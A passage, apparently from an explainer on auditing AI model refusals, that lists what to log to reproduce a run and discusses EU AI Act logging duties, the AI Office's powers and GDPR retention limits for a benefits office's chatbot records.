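| The temperature and other sampling settings | Reproduce the outcome distribution |
| The random draws or the generator's state, and details of the software and hardware | Replay the run with the same noise |
| Any action by a content filter | Tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal |
| The judge's version and instructions, and its label for each reply | Check whether a change in the rate came from the judge |

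The AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, but the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says this duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. In cases within its remit, the AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but this can't recover a chain of thought that nobody saved. The AI Office can also impose fines for up to five years after an infringement ends, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

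The prompts and replies may contain sensitive details about claimants, and the GDPR restricts how long an organisation can keep personal data, so a benefits office can't store every conversation indefinitely in case someone complains. It could keep full records for a limited period, and for longer when a conversation leads to a complaint. If it also runs the original prompt 100 times when the complaint arrives, the auditor will at least have a refusal rate for the right model version, even if the provider withdraws it before the investigation starts.
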